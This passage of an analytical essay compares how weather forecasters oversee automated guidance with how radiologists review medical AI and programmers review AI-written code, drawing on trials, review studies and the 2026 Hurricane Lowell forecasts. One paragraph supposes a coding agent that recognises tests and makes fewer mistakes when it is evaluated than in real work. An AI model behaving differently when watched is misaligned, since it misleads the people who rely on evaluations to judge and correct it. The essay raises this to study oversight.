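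Replays could also provide the missing measurement of skill loss. A trainer can ask for a forecast with the guidance hidden, then reveal the guidance and ask for another. The first forecast measures the forecaster's unaided ability, and the second measures how well she uses the guidance. If a service repeated this every year with cases of similar difficulty, it could detect a decline in unaided ability before an outage or a bad storm exposed it.

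All this takes experienced people away from the forecast desk, and somebody has to prepare the cases. An office short of meteorologists will probably drop practice first, even though its recruits need it most.

### Sharing control of severe-storm forecasts

Karstens and colleagues tested a new division of labour for severe storms. They wanted to replace yes-or-no warnings, a system that had changed little in about 65 years, with a continuous flow of probabilities that would move with each storm. Software identified and tracked storms and estimated how likely they were to produce severe weather. It updated its estimates for hail and damaging wind about every two minutes.

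The prototype had four levels of automation. Depending on the storm, forecasters could make the forecast themselves, use part of the automated one, or let the software produce and update it.

On a busy afternoon, leaving weak storms to the software gives a forecaster more time for the others. If 20 storms are in progress and each needs a fresh look every two minutes, she has six seconds for each. If she leaves 16 weak storms to the software, she has 30 seconds for each of the other four. She can spend that time checking evidence the software may have misread, or telling emergency managers how confident she is.

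Forecasters in the tests issued their forecasts on time while concentrating on communication, which emergency managers considered necessary. An earlier paper by the same team also found that forecasters could save time by using the automated forecast as a first guess. The evidence on workload is weaker. The researchers gave participants a standard workload questionnaire after each session, but the statistics in the 2018 paper come from software logs and one survey question to emergency managers. Those statistics show how forecasters used the automation but don't measure how hard they found the work at each level of automation.

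The team's earlier comparison found that fully automated probabilities could be more reliable than human forecasts, meaning that events given a 30% chance happened closer to 30% of the time. The automated forecasts also covered less area with false alarms, but they did worse than the human ones on other verification measures. Combining the two might therefore work better than using either alone, though the comparison did not test this.

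Forecasters used the automated first guess more each year. Karstens and colleagues connect this with improvements in the software, the guidance and the methods, and they think forecasters will need still better guidance before they trust it more. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters used the first guess better, because they might have accepted it more often either because it had improved or because accepting it was easier than checking it. Finding out which would require separate scores for the storms they took over and the ones they left automated. Comparing one year with another is also difficult, since the software, the storms and most of the people changed. Of the 30 forecaster places over the four years, only three went to people who had taken part before.

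It also matters whether the forecaster or the software goes first. Warning forecasters have traditionally used detection software as a safety net. They study the radar themselves, and an alarm prompts them to look again at anything they may have missed. When the software provides a first guess instead, the forecaster checks its draft for mistakes. This could create the same problem for warnings that the National Blend created for routine forecasts, where a complete forecast stays in place if the forecaster does nothing. Using the software as a safety net takes more human effort, but a person still makes the first judgment.

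### Keeping the forecast steady

Accuracy scores are calculated for each forecast separately, but people deciding whether to evacuate see a sequence. Suppose four successive forecasts miss a hurricane's landfall by 40 miles, alternating between east and west, while another four all miss by 40 miles to the east. Both sets have an average error of 40 miles, but the first would have shifted the predicted danger back and forth between two towns within a day.

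NHC therefore compares how much forecasts change from one cycle to the next as well as how far they miss. Cangialosi and colleagues report results from 2023 to 2025 for forecasts of storm positions around four and five days ahead. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts were more accurate and notably steadier than three leading global models and the bias-corrected consensus. They were also steadier than a simpler consensus and about as accurate. In the eastern Pacific, the simpler consensus was as accurate as the official forecasts, or slightly more so, but less steady. So forecasters made the track steadier with little or no loss of accuracy, at least compared with these models. The three-year comparison could not cover DeepMind's model, which joined NHC's guidance only in 2025.

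A simple rule shows both the benefit and the danger of changing a forecast gradually. Suppose a forecaster moves the official track halfway toward the latest guidance every six hours:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.5 × (guidance − old forecast)

If the guidance keeps switching between 40 and 100 miles offshore, the official forecast soon switches only between 60 and 80, a swing of 20 miles instead of 60. But if the guidance moves from 150 miles offshore to 30 and stays there because the storm is coming closer, the official forecast goes to 90, then 60, then 45. A town that prepares only when the forecast brings the storm within 50 miles will start 12 hours late.

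Software could apply this rule, so keeping a forecast steady does not require a person. Forecasters contribute more if they can tell a temporary swing from a real change, and adjust the forecast slowly for a swing and quickly for a real change. NHC's comparison cannot show whether they do this, because it does not include an automatically smoothed consensus. It also measures only how much a forecast moved, so a forecast that never changed would get a perfect score for consistency.

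Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Kauai and Niihau in Hawaii in September 2026, was a recent test of forecasters' judgment. The forecast track moved well to the east in the last three days before the storm's closest approach. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors for Lowell than any other guidance or the official forecast, but that its early forecasts jumped about while the official one moved gradually east. James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief, compared successive forecasts of where Lowell would be when it was closest to Hawaii, and judged that the official forecast had the right track sooner. Both findings can be true, because the error scores average many forecasts, most of them for times when Lowell was far out at sea, while Franklin looked at its closest approach, which mattered most to Hawaii.

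The warnings for Kauai County, which includes both islands, are less reassuring. On Thursday 3 September, the official forecast put Lowell's centre west of Niihau by Monday afternoon, with hurricane-force winds possible in the county (Big Island Now, *Lowell forecast to be west of Niʻihau by Monday afternoon*, 2026). As of late Saturday morning, a hurricane watch for the county looked likely later that day (Big Island Now, *Lowell expected to turn toward west-northwest by tonight*, 2026). By evening, forecasters had issued only a tropical storm watch there and limited the hurricane watch to a marine reserve (Maui Now, *Lowell forecast to make turn north on Sunday*, 2026).

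On Sunday they raised this to a tropical storm warning. MundoNow's *Hurricane Lowell Threatens* (2026) put the expected path roughly 100 to 200 miles west of Niihau. That afternoon the guidance shifted east again, so forecasters moved the official track "a little more eastward", according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Lowell Discussion Number 44* (2026). Late on Monday Lowell was passing just west of Niihau. By then a hurricane warning covered the county, and a gust on western Kauai had reached 84 mph, according to Qazinform's *Hurricane Lowell passes west of Niihau* (2026).

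Forecasters normally issue watches about 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds are due. Such winds were possible from Monday afternoon, so Saturday was the usual time to decide. The weaker watch gave residents less reason to prepare for a hurricane. Smoothing may not have affected that choice, which also depended on how far Lowell's strongest winds would reach. If forecasters had followed every jump in DeepMind's track, they might have issued a hurricane watch for the islands, cancelled it and issued it again.

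Still, excessive caution would produce a run of changes in one direction. If forecasters use all their evidence each time, the next change should be as likely to go west as east. One storm is too little evidence to tell, because four changes in a row will all go the same way one time in eight by chance, and the guidance for Lowell was moving east too. NHC could check, over several hundred forecasts, whether a change in one direction tends to be followed by another in the same direction. If so, forecasters are moving too slowly and could gain accuracy by making larger changes sooner.

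### Forecasting or advising

Forecasters have disagreed for half a century about which part of the job people should keep. In 1977 Snellman wanted forecasters to stay active at every range out to five days. He said he was torn, because he had promoted automated guidance for years and now thought some managers were taking it too far. Under the existing system, he wrote, forecasters used the computer's guidance or just passed it on, depending on how motivated they were. He thought this system would eventually make them obsolete.

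Snellman wanted forecasters to work with the computer while they were still developing the forecast. With a small computer in each office, they could run a rain model for a single river basin, look up past days with similar weather maps, or check the latest errors of the guidance. They could also see each value that went into a MOS forecast and judge whether any looked wrong. Snellman expected official forecasts to keep improving along with MOS if people stayed involved in this way.

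Others want forecasters to spend their time interpreting forecasts and advising the people who act on them. Stuart and colleagues, drawing on webinars and panel discussions from 2019 and 2020, describe a shift in emphasis toward this kind of support. They cite a 2015 suggestion that forecasting might become fully automatic within 10 to 20 years. They think it possible that, some decades from now, people will mostly develop algorithms, check results and deal with the users of forecasts. Their consensus gives people a larger role than that, particularly in communication and in helping others make decisions. Nearly all of them are meteorologists, so they had a professional interest in that conclusion, as Snellman did in his.

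The two views overlap, since an adviser also has to know when a forecast is likely to be wrong. They differ over whether she should still make forecasts herself, and at what range.

Snellman's side must show that forecasters improve on the best current guidance at the ranges where they want to keep editing. Western Region forecasters' 7% lead at 24 to 36 hours was over a single, fairly weak version of MOS. Since then, corrected guidance has beaten national forecasters on temperature at five to seven days, and DeepMind's model has beaten NHC on most hurricane tracks. This record no longer supports a general claim that people add value at all ranges, but it might fit a narrower one, such as that forecasters improve on the National Blend in the first heat wave of the year. A service could test that with a few seasons of saved forecasts.

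Snellman's comparison with an athlete who never practises also supports his side, but it is a better argument for making longer-range forecasts than for publishing them. Forecasters could write their own forecasts for days four to seven and have them scored, while the public still received the Blend. The practice would justify the staff time if offices that adopted it later handled dangerous weather in the first day or two of the forecast better than offices that did not.

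Those who favour having meteorologists advise emergency managers have to show that the advice leads to better decisions. The managers' gratitude is not enough evidence, because people can be pleased with advice that made no difference. Researchers could test this in a setting like the testbed that Karstens and colleagues used, where 27 emergency managers over three years made simulated decisions such as whether to sound sirens or move staff into position. They could give two such groups the same automated forecast, provide only one group with a meteorologist, and count the serious mistakes each group makes.

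Weather services also have to show that advisers can still recognise bad guidance after they stop making forecasts. Replaying past storms with errors planted in the guidance would test this directly. If advisers caught as many errors as working forecasters, the services could safely move more forecasters into advisory roles. If they caught far fewer, advisers would have to keep making some forecasts, even when the public no longer needed those forecasts.

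## How far the weather case applies to other AI systems

People who supervise other AI systems can have some, but not all, of the advantages that kept forecasters useful. Forecasters learn within days whether they were right, have their own observations to check, and can compare many models. Radiologists share some of these advantages, and in a large Swedish trial they found more breast cancer with AI than without it. Programmers who review AI-written code have fewer of them, and at one company the number of code changes per reviewer doubled in about a year.

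### The argument from precedent

The case for using weather forecasting as a precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasters oversaw guidance that came to outperform them.
2. Their judgment stayed useful under certain conditions.
3. Organisations can give other overseers the same conditions.
4. So other overseers' judgment can stay useful too.

The record supports the claim that guidance came to outperform forecasters, at least on routine temperatures several days ahead and on most hurricane tracks.

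The weather record gives only partial support to the claim that forecasters' judgment stayed useful. Forecasters beat MOS on low cloud in 1976 and real-time guidance on rapid intensification in 2023–25. But corrected guidance beat them on temperatures a week ahead, even though they had quick feedback and many models to compare there too. Quick feedback and multiple models therefore don't guarantee that a person will add anything. Forecasters seem to have also needed something else, such as fresh satellite pictures or a fault in the guidance that software had not yet corrected. Nobody has tested which of these conditions matter by removing them one at a time.

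"Useful" can also mean either better than the person alone or better than the software alone. A radiologist who finds more cancers with AI than without it is doing better work, even if the software alone would have found just as many. But to justify her role as an overseer, she has to improve on the software's results.

Organisations can give other overseers some of the conditions that weather forecasters have, but not all of them. A hospital or a software company can pay for scoring, a second system and more time per case, but a hospital can't ensure that a missed tumour is discovered within days.

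### When expert judgment deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but mostly did not. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set two requirements for trusting it. The expert's surroundings must contain valid cues, meaning things she can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. She must also have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Her confidence is a poor guide, because people often feel just as sure of judgments that have no skill behind them.

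An expert can meet these requirements for one task and fail them for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and give weather forecasters as one example, since they predict temperature and rain better than hail. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether radiologists or programmers in general can oversee AI. A programmer may be good at spotting slow database queries but poor at spotting security holes.

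Meeting the requirements also doesn't mean that an expert will beat a machine. People learn from many similar cases with clear outcomes, but developers need the same kind of cases to fit equations or train an AI model. The daily feedback that made forecasters skilled also made MOS possible. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do better than people when cues are weak, because algorithms apply them consistently, and when outcomes are highly predictable, mainly because people's attention lapses. They still want people to supervise algorithms and watch for changes in the environment, but they expect this to be difficult, citing research on automation bias.

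Forecasters also have the advantage that a forecast doesn't change the weather, so a forecaster who overrides the guidance still finds out whether it was right. A programmer who rejects a piece of code usually never learns how it would have run. When a judgment does affect the outcome, feedback can even be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them.

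### Six points of comparison

| | Weather guidance | AI for medical images | AI-written software |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon and how clearly errors become known | Within days, for almost every forecast | Fairly soon for false alarms, up to years for missed cancers | Minutes for a crash, years or never for a hidden flaw |
| Evidence independent of the system | Radar, satellite and station observations, though models use many of them too | Symptoms, earlier scans and biopsies, but often the same image | Running the program, and knowing what it is for |
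| Several systems to compare | Many models, some with shared errors | A second radiologist or another AI product | Other AI reviewers, which may share errors |
| Acts or advises | Advises, though unedited grids still go out | Mostly advises, but may decide how many people read a scan | Writes the product itself, sometimes with automatic approval |
| Can respond to being monitored | No | No | Possibly |
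| Amount to review | A few storms, or a large grid of routine values | Hundreds of images a week, most of them normal | Twice as much per reviewer at one company |

Organisations can improve some of these conditions. A hospital has to wait for the outcome of today's scans, but it can have radiologists read old scans whose outcomes are known, then give them the answer a minute later. A software company could do the same with old code that turned out to contain a serious bug. Both exercises would resemble forecasters' practice on past storms.

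Independence is harder to arrange than the table suggests. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. People also tend to overlook this correlation. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a radiologist and the software both flag the same faint shadow, their readings rest on one piece of evidence, so she should be less sure than if a positive blood test had supported her reading instead.

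People have less time to correct a system that acts than one that only advises. Hurricane forecasters have hours to consider the guidance, but a software agent may delete files before anybody reads its plan, unless the organisation requires approval for each action and accepts the delay.

A weather model produces the same output whether or not a forecaster looks at it, so a thousand verified forecasts are good evidence about the next one in similar weather. But a coding agent's instructions and files may reveal that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. Suppose an agent makes serious mistakes in 1% of tasks that look like tests and 5% of ordinary ones. An inspector who gives it 1,000 obvious tests will find about 10 mistakes and expect the same rate in real work, where the agent will make about 50 per 1,000 tasks. She can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of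 real work afterwards. The history of weather forecasting offers no evidence on whether that is enough, because forecasters have never had to deal with a model that behaves differently when tested.

### Reading medical images

Medical images are a fairly good match for weather guidance, since doctors can often check the AI's advice against a later diagnosis. The strongest evidence comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, one read the rest, and the software also helped them with their decisions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning,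 brings together the results:

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, is the closest equivalent to a forecaster's record of misses. It is a key quality indicator of screening programmes, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, but the trial established that AI support was not appreciably worse. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would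 never have caused harm.

MASAI is a success for cooperation, but it doesn't measure what radiologists added to the software. The trial compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, and had no group in which the software read alone. In weather terms, it compared the official forecast with an unaided forecaster's, but didn't test the guidance on its own. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI alone performed about as well as the original readers of past screening mammograms. The radiologists in MASAI probably did add something if their mistakes differed from the software's.

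Some hospitals have tried to keep the readers of a mammogram from making the same mistakes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the software's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. Like the Phoenix forecasters, the radiologists had to form their own view of the evidence, but here the software's score was used afterwards to catch cases they might have missed.

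Other medical results are less encouraging. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, although this evidence comes from smaller or weaker studies than MASAI. In a randomised trial using written case histories, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors' added value was −16 percentage points, much worse than anything in the hurricane tables. This was a single trial, and the doctors couldn't examine the patient or ask about anything the case history left out.

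Everyday hospital work provides less feedback than a screening trial. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. The researchers say the radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or may have begun to defer to it.

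Whether it was better for radiologists to reject 12 of every 100 flags instead of 30 depends on how many of the flags were false. If 10 in every 100 were false, a radiologist who rejected 30 must have dismissed at least 20 real clots, while one who rejected 12 may have dismissed only 2, so the change was probably for the better. If 25 in every 100 were false, a radiologist who rejected only 12 must have accepted at least 13 false alarms. A weather service could settle a question like this quickly, because it knows what weather followed each forecast.

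The hospital system had follow-up scans within 30 days for only 3.8% of patients. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot according to either the radiologist or the AI. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The average number of these scans each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4, and patients' death rates stayed about the same. That is reassuring about the whole arrangement but is weak evidence about whether the radiologists' disagreements with the software helped.

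### Reviewing AI-written software

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which lets colleagues read and discuss the change before somebody merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

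The company reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, which removes changes common to everyone in a given month, is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46.

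Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the earlier review shares still held in early 2025, then for every 100 pull requests at that time the numbers changed roughly like this:

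| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People were doing more reviewing than before, including more of the careful kind. But the number of changes that got no human review rose about ninefold, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. A reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, so the counts alone can't show how much of this was oversight in name only.

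Two measures of quality hardly changed. The company merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they provide very little evidence about whether review still worked.

The merge rate partly measures the reviewers, since it goes up if they stop looking, whatever the quality of the code. Calling it "flat" is also generous, because the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happened after the merge. But reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, and the share of pull requests reverted fell only because all pull requests rose faster, to 1.8 times. A revert also requires somebody to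 notice the problem. Most of the AI-written code was less than a year old when the study ended, which is too soon for some security flaws to surface or for programmers to discover that the code is hard to maintain. The study's measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, according to He and colleagues.

The stable revert rate has at least three possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Human review may never have caught many of the errors that lead to reverts, in which case the company lost little by cutting it. Or the code may contain errors that nobody has found yet. The company could tell these apart by randomly assigning some pull requests to careful human review and counting the faults in both groups a year later.

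This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which He and colleagues consider close to the best case for gains in output. Human review varies widely elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, but comments per line of code fell for every kind of pull request. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

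### Experiments on people working with AI

Hundreds of experiments have compared people working with AI to people working alone, and some have also tested the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. It reported differences in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, so if people's test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.5 means 5 points.

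According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person worsened its results by 0.54. Forecasters now face the second situation on hurricane tracks.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeat the review for generative AI, which produces text, code or images. They cover 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers caution that this division may not be the cause. AI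 agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step, so individual figures may contain errors. The overall pattern is more credible because it agrees with the 2024 result.

As with hurricane models, it can be hard to know beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better. But someone who oversees a system with a long record often knows, and these experiments suggest that she should then rarely intervene.

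The experiments also do not show that people make up for AI's weaknesses on unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, cites a study by Liu and colleagues that tested people and AI together on examples unlike the AI's training data. On three difficult tasks, the teams did not beat the AI alone.

Forecasters have a large advantage over the people in these experiments because they find out what happened. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. In the typical experiment, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned the right answers. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants got the answers. In those conditions, people with AI did slightly better (by 0.12) than the better of the two alone, compared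 with a shortfall of 0.17 where participants got no answers. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its output, with a gain of 0.30 where participants got the answers and a loss of 0.31 where they did not.

No experiment in the set randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. But an effect of feedback would fit what happened in the western United States, where official rain forecasts improved after forecasters began to receive weekly scores. If Berger and colleagues are right, most laboratory studies underestimate what a trained overseer with good feedback can do. Those studies may be quite accurate about an overseer who rarely learns the outcomes.

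### The difference in pace

Forecasters had decades to get used to guidance, but Snellman thought they might still have needed about three years to learn everything they could add to one new model. At the company studied by He and colleagues, three new generations of AI model arrived between September 2025 and February 2026, and the company replaced its main coding tool within a year.

A reviewer needs time to learn how a particular system fails. Suppose a coding model makes one subtle mistake in one of every 100 changes, and a programmer reviews 10 changes a day. If she notices the mistake each time, she will see it about once every two weeks, or six times in three months. If a new version arrives with different faults, she has to start again. She may also keep looking for a mistake that the new version no longer makes.

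Medical AI also changes from one version to the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers the two hardly differed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A radiologist who upgraded would therefore see an improvement on cancers that people were already finding, and might wrongly assume that the software had also improved on cancers that people missed.

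People can adapt to some extent within months. Developers in the study by He and colleagues were producing about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they began using AI and about twice as many after nine months, even though the tools kept changing. But they were learning to produce more, and they could see their output immediately. Learning to spot a system's rare mistakes takes longer because people have to find out about the mistakes before they can learn from them.

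Forecasting now changes faster than it used to. DeepMind's hurricane model beat the official track forecasts in its first season at NHC and again in the next. Those two years deserve more weight as a precedent for fast-changing AI than the forty before them. Organisations can also choose to adopt AI more slowly. Germany's weather service tested its AI model alongside the conventional one, and a software company could similarly keep an old version running until people had a record of how the new one performed. The company would miss some of the new version's benefits in the meantime, and its competitors might not wait.

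### A hopeful model or a favourable exception

On the hopeful view, weather forecasting shows how people can work with machines that are usually better than they are. Official forecasts improved for decades as computers took over more of the work, and forecasters improved the computer forecasts more when they chose their changes carefully. In MASAI, radiologists using AI likewise found more cancers with fewer readings, and they didn't need to be better than the AI on average to do so.

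On the other reading, forecasting was an unusually favourable case for human oversight, and there were still problems. Forecasters in Winnipeg apparently neglected their observations, and some in Texas spent hours on edits that barely improved the forecasts. Researchers found these problems because they had forecast scores. Without them, the same habits could last for years in a hospital or a software company before anybody noticed, and by then the AI would have changed several times.

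The pessimistic reading has a stronger case that bad oversight is hard to notice. Each of weather forecasting's advantages that another field lacks makes it harder to learn whether that field's overseers are helping. For example, the software company can't tell from two years of records what its reviewers caught.

The weather case is a weaker guide to how much people could contribute. Forecasters had good feedback but little left to correct, because their guidance had become very accurate. An AI system that often makes mistakes a competent person would recognise leaves its overseer much more to correct, and in the experiments, people added most where they were better than the AI. A programmer today may improve AI-written code far more than a forecaster improves next week's temperatures. That advantage will shrink as the systems improve, and the programmer may not know when it has gone unless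 somebody measures it. Few researchers do. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.
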